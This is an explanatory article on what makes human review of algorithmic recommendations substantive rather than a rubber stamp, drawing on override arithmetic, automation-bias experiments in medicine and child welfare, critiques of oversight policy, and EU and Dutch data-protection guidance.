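# What makes human review of algorithmic recommendations substantive rather than a rubber stamp

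## What does a reviewer have to do for the review to count?

In human review of algorithmic recommendations, a computer system proposes a decision and a person looks at the proposal before it takes effect. Banks use this process for loan applications, hospitals for scans, employers for shortlists and welfare offices for suspected overpayments. The recommendation is the system's output, which may be a score, a ranking, a draft or a yes or no. The reviewer is the person who must look at it, and an override is a decision that departs from it. The system need not use machine learning, since a few fixed rules that a programmer wrote years ago can also recommend that an office stop a payment.

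Organisations add a reviewer as a safeguard but often leave the job vague. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) and found that writers invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Organisations usually adopt such a system because they expect better decisions than their staff make unaided, but then, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes, they put those same imperfect people in charge of watching it. Even a reviewer who would make more mistakes than the system when deciding alone can improve its results by overruling it in the right cases and leaving the others alone.

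In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, which checks individual recommendations, from systemic oversight, which checks the system as a whole. They add a compliance layer for officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who notices over many scans that the model's performance has drifted, and retrains it, is doing systemic oversight. Neither can replace the other. A caseworker with one family's file can find a payslip that belongs to somebody else, but cannot see from that file that the system treats one group of families more harshly than another. An audit can show that 5% of recommendations are wrong without identifying which families were affected.

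### Counting corrections and new errors

Review is substantive if it can change the outcome and corrects more errors than it introduces. It is a rubber stamp if the office records it but it has almost no effect on whether a wrong recommendation goes through. The time a reviewer spends on a file, whether thirty seconds or an hour, does not settle which it is. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), asks whether decisions get better. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how review becomes a rubber stamp when an organisation keeps its nominal oversight but loses the capacity to scrutinise anything.

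For a yes-or-no decision the definition comes down to three numbers. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let c be the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and f the false override rate, the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Without review, a share e of all decisions is wrong. The reviewer repairs c·e of them and spoils f·(1−e) that were fine, so the share of errors after review is e − c·e + f·(1−e). Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

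c·e > f·(1−e).

Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of the 100 wrong recommendations | 45 | 5 |
| Overrides of the 900 right recommendations | 5 | 45 |
| Detection rate (c) | 45% | 5% |
| False override rate (f) | 0.6% | 5% |
| Share of all cases overridden | 5% | 5% |
| Errors left after review | 60 | 140 |

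A manager who looks only at how often reviewers disagree with the system will see no difference between these two reviewers. Reviewer B changed 50 decisions and so is not a rubber stamp, but the office would have done better with no review. B did no better than someone overriding one case in twenty at random, which would, on average, reverse 5 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones.

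In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) use the same calculation for language models that override an answer reached by vote. The change in accuracy equals the override rate times the difference between the share of overrides that correct an error and the share that create one. For reviewer A that is 5% × (90% − 10%), a gain of 4 percentage points, and for reviewer B it is a loss of 4. Review of a yes-or-no decision therefore improves accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The models in the paper answered competition mathematics questions, where an override can also replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged. The same can happen when a reviewer sets a sum of money or rewrites a draft, so in such work c should count only the overrides that end in a right answer.

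A reviewer has to accept correct recommendations as well as catch wrong ones. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested setups in which one language model answers, the same or another model reviews the answer, and the first model revises it. Models that reviewed their own work detected more errors than any other reviewer, but accuracy did not rise significantly because they also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. They made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different model family. The damage stayed small only because the answering model returned the same correct answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. No person took part, so the study illustrates how false rejections can offset the benefit of detecting more errors, but it provides little evidence about human review in offices.

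People can override selectively. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare service whose risk tool sometimes displayed a miscalculated score. Call workers drew on other information and overrode the tool more often when the displayed score was badly off, although many of those overrides needed a supervisor's approval. In the experiment reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), overrides corrected about as many errors as they introduced. The AI was right in 66.7% of cases, participants followed 81.6% of its correct recommendations, and their final decisions were right 66.1% of the time. These figures imply that participants overrode about 35% of the wrong recommendations. Overrides therefore corrected an error in about 11.7% of all cases and introduced one in about 12.3%.

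Later research has not settled the matter. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. By its count, the tested intervention had a positive effect in seven experiments, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to professional caseworkers.

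### Why a more accurate system is harder to improve

Dividing both sides of the inequality by e and by f gives c/f > (1−e)/e. The detection rate must therefore exceed 9 times the false override rate when 10% of recommendations are wrong, and 99 times when 1% are wrong. A reviewer who overrides 2% of correct recommendations needs a detection rate above 18% when the error share is 10%. When it is 1%, the detection rate would have to exceed 198%, which is impossible, so even a reviewer who caught every error would leave more errors than the system made alone.

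The detection rate may fall as well, because the errors a better system still makes tend to be harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial face-recognition systems had scored as similar. A strict setting lets fewer false matches through, but the faces in those that remain look more alike. Volunteers wrongly accepted about 8.5% of the false matches from the most lenient settings and 21% of those from the strictest. They also accepted only 67% of the true matches, so f was 33%. At the strictest settings, where c was 79%, review reduces total errors only if more than about 29% of the matches that reach the reviewer are false.

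That 29% is not a usable estimate for a border post. The researchers picked the hardest true and false matches, counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, and made nine of every twelve pairs false, which may have made people more likely to answer "different". The volunteers also did not see the algorithm's decision, and seeing it could well have made them more likely to go along with it. Edakoth and colleagues regard the detection rate of roughly 80% as support for human review. It is if false matches are the only error that matters, but the support is weaker when wrongly rejected true matches are counted too.

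A system's accuracy can also make reviewers check its output less carefully. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) point out that higher accuracy strengthens trust, and that people who think a system is highly reliable often stop evaluating its output critically.

Errors seldom do equal harm in practice, though the calculation so far has counted them equally. Suppose each recommendation is to stop a payment, and wrongly stopping one does k times as much harm as wrongly continuing one. Review then reduces harm when k·c·e > f·(1−e). With k at 10 and e at 10%, c need only exceed 0.9 times f, so even reviewer B does slightly more good than harm. B's review helps only because the office should not be stopping payments on the basis of these recommendations at all. Accepting all 1,000 does 1,000 units of harm, compared with 900 for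 rejecting them all.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, which happens at rate 1−c in the notation above, and underreliance means rejecting right ones, which happens at rate f. Training staff to be more suspicious may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Common research measures can fail to show this. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 studies reported how often participants agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the participants were right to do so. A person who agrees with a wrong recommendation might also have made the same mistake unaided, so some researchers count only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the system's.

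Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, is one possible cause of overreliance. The idea comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Following a bad cue is an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the system gave no warning and they assumed all was well.

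Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult contrary evidence that is within reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Putting the bank statement on the reviewer's screen might therefore help with the weak form but do little for the strong one. If no contrary evidence was available, or the workload made checking unreasonable, they count a wrong acceptance as overreliance but not as automation bias. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err discount its advice even where it outperforms them.

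### An invented case and its four parts

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office runs a system that compares bank records with what claimants have declared. The system recommends suspending a family's housing benefit for undeclared income, and a caseworker must accept or override the recommendation before the payment stops.

Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against the income welfare recipients had reported, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Reviewers can make a large difference even when the system stays the same. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, varied the chance that a reviewer successfully corrects a real error that the AI has flagged. Raising it from 60%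 to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that reached the target from 17 to 21 when the office relied on AI-flagged cases alone, and from 24 to 27 when it combined them with ordinary review. These results are modelled from assumed rates, but they show why an office needs to measure its reviewers' performance separately from its software's.

The caseworker in the invented case could ask "is this right?" and accept the recommendation because it seems plausible. Or the caseworker could examine the recommendation's claims and assumptions. It makes a falsifiable claim, one that obtainable evidence could show to be false, that the family's income in March was above the limit. The caseworker can check this against payslips and a bank statement. The recommendation also depends on an unstated assumption that bank deposits are income. A loan from a sister or a refund would also appear as a deposit,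 so the system could record the March deposits correctly and still be wrong about the family's income.

The recommendation also depends on choices about how to categorise people and cases. One such choice is who counts as part of the household. If an adult son moved out in February, his wages should perhaps not be in the sum. Another is how to label the past cases from which the developers built the system. If the cases labelled "fraud" included families who had merely misread a form, the system now flags honest mistakes as well as deceit. The recommendation also rules out an alternative, which is to ask the family for documents first and suspend nothing until they have had time to answer.

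Each part gives the reviewer something definite to check, such as a payslip, the source of a deposit, a list of who lives at the address or a letter that nobody has sent, whereas "Is this right?" does not. The hypothesis is that definite questions help a reviewer tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and so raise c by more than they raise f, while general suspicion raises both. It could easily fail, because the evidence may not be in the file, the caseworker may tick four boxes as mechanically as one, or the questions may lead the caseworker to find fault with correct recommendations. When 10% of recommendations are wrong, the questions reduce the total number of errors only if they raise c by more than nine percentage points for every point they add to f.

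## How often do reviewers catch wrong recommendations when nothing special is done?

An office can't tell whether a procedure raises the detection rate unless it knows the rate without the procedure. Many measurements come from laboratories, where researchers plant wrong recommendations and so know which ones a reviewer should reject. Field data are scarcer because somebody first has to find out that a recommendation was wrong.

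### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion on the screen

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was the output of an AI system, though the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

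| Reader | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy over 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |
| Someone who accepts every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The detection rate, counting only overrides that ended in the right category, ranged from about 20% for inexperienced readers to about 46% for very experienced ones. All three groups also overrode nearly one in five correct suggestions. The last column weights accuracy on right and wrong suggestions by the number of each. By that measure, two of the three groups were less accurate than someone who accepted every suggestion unread would have been. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that wrongly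 placed an image in a higher category.

These numbers can't be used as estimates for a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The high error rate could bias the result either way. Readers who notice several bad suggestions may become more careful than they would be at work, where errors are rare. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot separate mistakes the suggestions caused from those the readers would have made anyway.

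*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a 2025 experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which flagged an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false markings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when the markings were hidden, but in only 7 of 30 when they were shown. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Every group saw something suspicious in more than a third of the unaided readings, so the AI can't be blamed for all of the false suspicions. The groups were small, and a reader who moved one step up the rating scale had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

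Experience thus protected readers completely in one experiment and only partly in the other. Neither is large enough to say which result is typical.

Both experiments concern errors of commission, but errors of omission may be as harmful. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study had only ten readers and its test set contained unusually many errors, but it compared the same readers with and without the AI. The result suggests that reviewers who wait for a flag search less thoroughly where none appears.

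Reviewers may also follow wrong advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. Some apparent automation bias may therefore come from the difficulty of judging any advice when one is unsure of the answer.

### Physicians with a language model

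A language model can give a whole diagnosis with supporting argument, whereas the simulated system in the mammography experiment gave a category. Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan randomised 44 physicians to receive either ChatGPT-4o's ordinary diagnostic advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could ignore the model and use conventional resources instead.

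*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the report of that trial, gives a mean reasoning score of 84.9% for physicians who received sound advice on all six cases and 73.3% for those who received flawed advice on three of them, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If so, accuracy probably fell by roughly twice as much on the three cases with flawed advice.

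*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The damage occurred even though using it was optional. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that training is useless, but it does show that a considerable problem remained after this amount of training.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, used a newer model and a different control group. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of them. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating produced jointly by three other language models. The second group scored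 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since no group received error-free advice, the trial does not measure how much the errors lowered scores, but it indicates that physicians who saw only the advice missed errors they could have caught with a warning.

Neither trial shows whether physicians who accepted a wrong answer had held a better one before. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) records the unaided answers of 46 physicians as well. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time, with a wide confidence interval of 51.0% to 78.4%. In the other third or so, the advice led the physician to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. Supporting citations changed the rate considerably, as the later section on checking claims discusses.

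The same physicians were nevertheless more accurate with the model than without it, at 82.6% against 70.8%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. They didn't always follow the model, whether it was right or wrong, but they gained more from its good corrections than they lost from its bad ones. An organisation that compared only average accuracy would call the arrangement a success and miss the cases where physicians gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one.

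A reviewer's own judgement can also be too weak to serve as a check. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 247 physicians made treatment decisions for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each physician made one decision without advice and the rest with it. The unaided decisions were optimal only 47.1% of the time, though the researchers had picked complex cases in which their model also performed poorly. In such cases, a physician who disagrees with the system has little reason to assume that the system, rather than the physician, is wrong.

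### Better than the person, but better than the system?

Most trials test whether a person does better with a system than without one. An organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know whether the person and the system together do better than the system alone. The two together can do better than one of them alone but no better than the other.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez discusses at length, fifty physicians diagnosed written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference well within chance, even though GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The written cases already contained the facts that somebody in a clinic would have to get from the patient, so the model's advantage there is probably smaller.

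Later work is more favourable to clinicians using a language model, at least when they are compared with unaided clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises meta-analyses (studies that pool results from many trials) from the same year, in which the clinicians with a model did better on several diagnostic measures. The size of the effect varied with the model, study design and type of case, and the risk of publication bias was substantial. The paper also mentions another trial by Goh's group, on managing patients, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

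The results look better where the system marks a spot that a person can then examine. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the standard practice of two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. During colonoscopy, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn cancerous) in 54.8% of patients when a system marked possible growths in real time, against 40.4% without it.

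Sánchez proposes that the difference comes from how hard the system's output is to check. A doctor can inspect a marked patch of bowel in a moment, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. That explanation fits the results, though none of the trials tested it. Neither screening trial shows how often doctors caught the system's errors. MASAI compared the AI and its readers with two human readers, so the AI's detections alone could explain the extra cancers found, even if the readers corrected none of its errors.

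### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

The Allegheny child-welfare study mentioned earlier is a rare record of wrong recommendations that reached experienced staff by accident. From August 2016, hotline workers who took a call about possible neglect or abuse saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a tool computed from the county's records. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the screen labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. A worker could still decline the referral with a supervisor's approval.

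For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros, so the tool computed some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores workers saw with scores recalculated later. Workers chose to investigate 66% of all referrals that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, which means they overrode 34% of the labels overall and 43% of the wrong ones.

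The difference is real but modest. A worker may be right to override a correctly calculated label, because the score covers only risk as it appears in administrative records, while the decision also depends on what the caller says, recent investigations and the staff available. If every such override were a mistake, the overrides would have introduced more errors than they corrected, since about 40% of the labels would have had to be wrong for the reverse to be true, and the displayed scores were usually correct or close to it.

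Scores that were too low give stronger evidence that workers caught errors. Among referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the others. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case, or accepted the family for services, for more than half of the underestimated referrals, compared with 15% of the rest. Workers investigated referrals that should have carried the mandatory label at nearly the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

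Workers were worse at noticing inflated scores. Outside the highest band, they investigated families with overestimated scores about as often as families with correct ones. This matters because unnecessary investigations also harm families. The asymmetry need not hold elsewhere. The same paper cites research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human calculation errors. They tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

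The hotline workers took some account of the tool. They investigated 71% of the referrals that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% of those that would have qualified before the tool was introduced. Their discretion did not appear to widen racial gaps, since investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children.

### What an override rate leaves out

Public bodies can easily count overrides, but they can seldom tell which were right. The Allegheny researchers could tell only because a fault had left a second set of scores for comparison. Without those recalculated scores, they would have known only that the workers overrode a third of the mandatory labels.

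Frequent overrides can also do harm. Judges in several US jurisdictions often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and some studies find that they treat Black defendants more severely than White defendants with the same risk score. A high override rate suggests that reviewers aren't rubber-stamping recommendations, but it doesn't show that they are improving decisions. A low rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers could be carefully checking a very accurate system or approving its recommendations without reading them.

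An average can also hide a group of cases that nobody reviews. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined how employers use recruitment tools that score applicants for their fit with a job. Most employers regarded the tools as support for a human decision, since a hiring manager looked at a dashboard and picked who went forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence often suggested managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. In its case study, a manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the "green" candidates, opens some of the "amber" ones and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them.

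Suppose such a tool marks 200 of 1,000 applicants green and 800 red, and 40 of the reds are suitable. The manager carefully reads only the green files and turns down 100 of them. The override rate is 10%, which looks like active review, but the detection rate among the 40 wrongly rejected applicants is zero. No one discovers these mistakes later, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job.

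The ICO gives no count of employers or of wrongly rejected applicants, so its findings show a pattern of neglect but not how much harm it caused. High application numbers help to explain the pattern. The later discussion of working conditions covers the effects of workload and of making overrides burdensome.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Results like these lead some critics to reject human oversight as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. These policies let an agency use an algorithm provided a person can intervene. This protects the public only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and Green argues that most of the evidence indicates they cannot.

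His examples include police in London, who judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were, according to a 2020 study. He adds that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Green also expects review to fail because agencies ask staff to oversee systems that predict better than the staff do, and he considers judging a prediction harder than making one. This argument is weaker than his evidence, since a caseworker can still correct the system when the caseworker has relevant information that the system lacks.

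He also argues that when agencies rely on oversight that does not work, the promise of human review makes a doubtful system easier to defend and lets managers and vendors blame the reviewer when harm follows. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a false face match, the police chief blamed careless detective work, although by the chief's own account the technology was wrong 96% of the time.

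Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge. He also argues that even reviewers with perfect judgement would not fix a system with an unjust purpose, since their competence would make it harder to argue for abolishing it.

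Green proposes making agencies justify a system in writing before adopting it, not removing the reviewers and letting the algorithms run alone. An agency could not use the system until the public or an elected body had approved it. The justification would have to show that the use crosses no "red line", such as a violation of basic rights, that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for what is at stake. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that people can perform it. Green suggests testing this in the laboratory with laypeople, then with the practitioners who will use the system, and monitoring the system once it is in use. Until an agency has such evidence, Green thinks everyone should presume that the oversight does not work.

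### What the hotline workers had

Green gives the Allegheny result half a sentence and counters it with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The Allegheny result deserves more attention because it shows trained staff doing, in their actual work, part of what he says people cannot do. It also raises the question of what those staff had that laboratory participants lack.

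The study's first suggested explanation is that workers could hear the caller's account and open the county's data system, which still held the correct history when the tool read it as zero. Access to evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment had the mammogram in front of them and still followed most of the wrong suggestions. The difference may be how plainly the evidence contradicts the recommendation. A worker can check the file for an earlier removal of a child from the home, but a radiologist has to use judgement to categorise a shadow on an image.

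The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits might do worse; *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises this possibility but could not test it. Experienced people may also lose skill. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced a detection system, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months after. The comparison, which Sánchez reviews, was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

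The workers' job gave them other reasons to question the score. The tool gave no explanation for it, the county did not expect them to follow it every time, and a mistake could endanger a real child. Nobody varied these conditions separately, so their individual effects are unknown. An office also cannot count on reviewers learning from experience that a system is faulty. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The results of each treatment could have revealed the error, but the physicians struggled to learn from them.

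The Allegheny case therefore refutes Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, if he means it without exception, but it does not undermine his proposal that agencies find out beforehand how their workers handle faulty scores. The county found out only by accident and after the fact. Participants in Green's tests would need the records they would have at work. Laypeople who saw only a score and a short summary could not have noticed the missing history, and an agency might wrongly conclude that its trained staff would miss it too.

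They also need to face more than one kind of error. The Allegheny fault made the score inconsistent with the file, so a worker could find it by reading the file. If the tool had counted every past event correctly but relied on a poor measure of danger to the child, its inputs would have matched the records, and the same workers might have missed the error.

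## What do laws and regulators require of the reviewer?

Green wants agencies to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. Most of the law starts with the simpler question of whether a person made the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a family's housing benefit would normally count as such an effect.

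An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if legislation authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. These conditions do not apply when a human reviewer decides every case, so an organisation has a reason to describe its process that way even if the reviewer does very little.

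### Why a token reviewer does not count

The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national privacy regulators, has endorsed guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply the system's output without any influence on the result. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

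In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for automated decisions that a person approves only as a formality. He worried that this approval would be enough to exempt them from the rules for automated decisions. His criteria for real human agency are how much time the person has for each task, their qualifications, their liability for mistakes, the support they get, how far they have to adapt to the system, what information they can see and whether they can change the decision. One of his cases was social-media moderation, where poorly paid workers without legal training often had a few seconds to judge each post that an algorithm had flagged.

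The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then refused. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that only supplies recommendations may therefore fall under the rule if its customers add little judgement of their own.

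### The Dutch authority's questions for an office

The guidelines do not explain how an office would recognise competence or real influence. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tried to make this practical in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft with several pages of questions for the people who design a review process and those who carry it out. The AP stresses that the draft is not a checklist, since the relevant questions depend on the decision.

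The AP expects reviewers to be able to use information that the system did not process. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and an address field may be blank because the authorities are protecting someone's location. A reviewer may need to phone the person to ask. It also warns that such questions can be intrusive and that privacy law limits what an office may collect.

Reviewers should know how the system reaches its results, which factors it uses and how often it is wrong. Without some insight into the algorithm, they would have to redo the whole evaluation to weigh its result. The AP asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the system. It accepts that one person may be unable to master both a medical speciality and the workings of a model, and suggests a team in such cases.

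The AP also considers formal authority insufficient. In one of its examples, a manager sees at once that the software has linked an underperformance alert to the wrong employee, but nobody has told the manager how to change the record. In a real case, Polish employment offices gave staff a handbook warning that the system recorded every correction. Staff who feared punishment for mistakes rarely overrode the profile the algorithm had assigned to a job seeker.

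The AP sets no minimum time per case, because the right minimum depends on what is at stake. It asks how many cases reviewers handle each day and whether they have a quota. It also wants organisations to involve reviewers in designing the process, test the system with them before using it, and record how much humans are involved and at what stage. The organisation should remain responsible for the outcome, so that it cannot blame the reviewer for problems caused by a badly designed process.

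Some of the AP's suggestions would change the review itself. An office could ask reviewers to decide some cases before the system does, mix randomly chosen people in with those the system flagged, or plant misleading data to see whether reviewers notice. The AP mentions these as possibilities and reports no trials of them. It also recommends training about automation bias, which may help, although the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice.

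### Assumptions the European supervisor rejects

A 2025 paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. The paper does not offer a legal interpretation.

Designers may wrongly assume that a system will only meet the conditions they planned for, or that it will hand unusual cases to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out that a system may continue despite registering high uncertainty unless someone has built in a way to stop it. A benefits system, for instance, should pass a case to a caseworker when income records conflict with what the claimant declared.

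Seven assumptions concern how people and systems work together:

- that automation does not influence human judgement;
- that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it;
- that the overseer has the authority to decide;
- that a person and a machine together do better;
- that the overseer has workable means of overriding the system;
- that explanations improve oversight;
- that oversight can make up for a defective system.

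The remaining three concern the overseers, whom organisations expect to know what to do, be able to do it and have the right intentions.

When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, an external advisory group had no authority to change how Ofqual applied it. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

Reviewers' intentions get less attention in the legal tests. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Those who received recommendations from a system built to reduce bias were no more likely to follow them than those who received recommendations from a system without that correction. Employees also tended to put their company's interests above fairness. These people could presumably have passed a test of competence and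 authority and still approved discriminatory decisions.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The overseer needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the output, freedom to override it and intentions that suit the role. The time needed for review depends on the judgement involved. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quick, but deciding whether the driver is committing an offence takes longer. Organisations should provide decent working conditions and ensure that staff do not fear the consequences of an override.

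The EDPS paper recommends that systems give confidence scores and a clear rationale for each output. A rationale can give the reviewer something to check, but it can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. The paper itself cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

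The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposes that offices where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should, by default, treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and build their safeguards accordingly. These offices would then not start by assuming that a caseworker's signature had made the decision human. The proposal is useful, but it has no legal force.

### Uber's drivers

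On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a €824,990,000 fine against Uber for how it had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Software tracked drivers' behavior and customers' opinions of them. According to the AP's announcement, quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), the software automatically deactivated an account when it detected suspected fraud or when ratings were too low. "There was no human assessment here," the AP added. The deactivations were temporary at first, but persistently low ratings led to permanent ones. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed.

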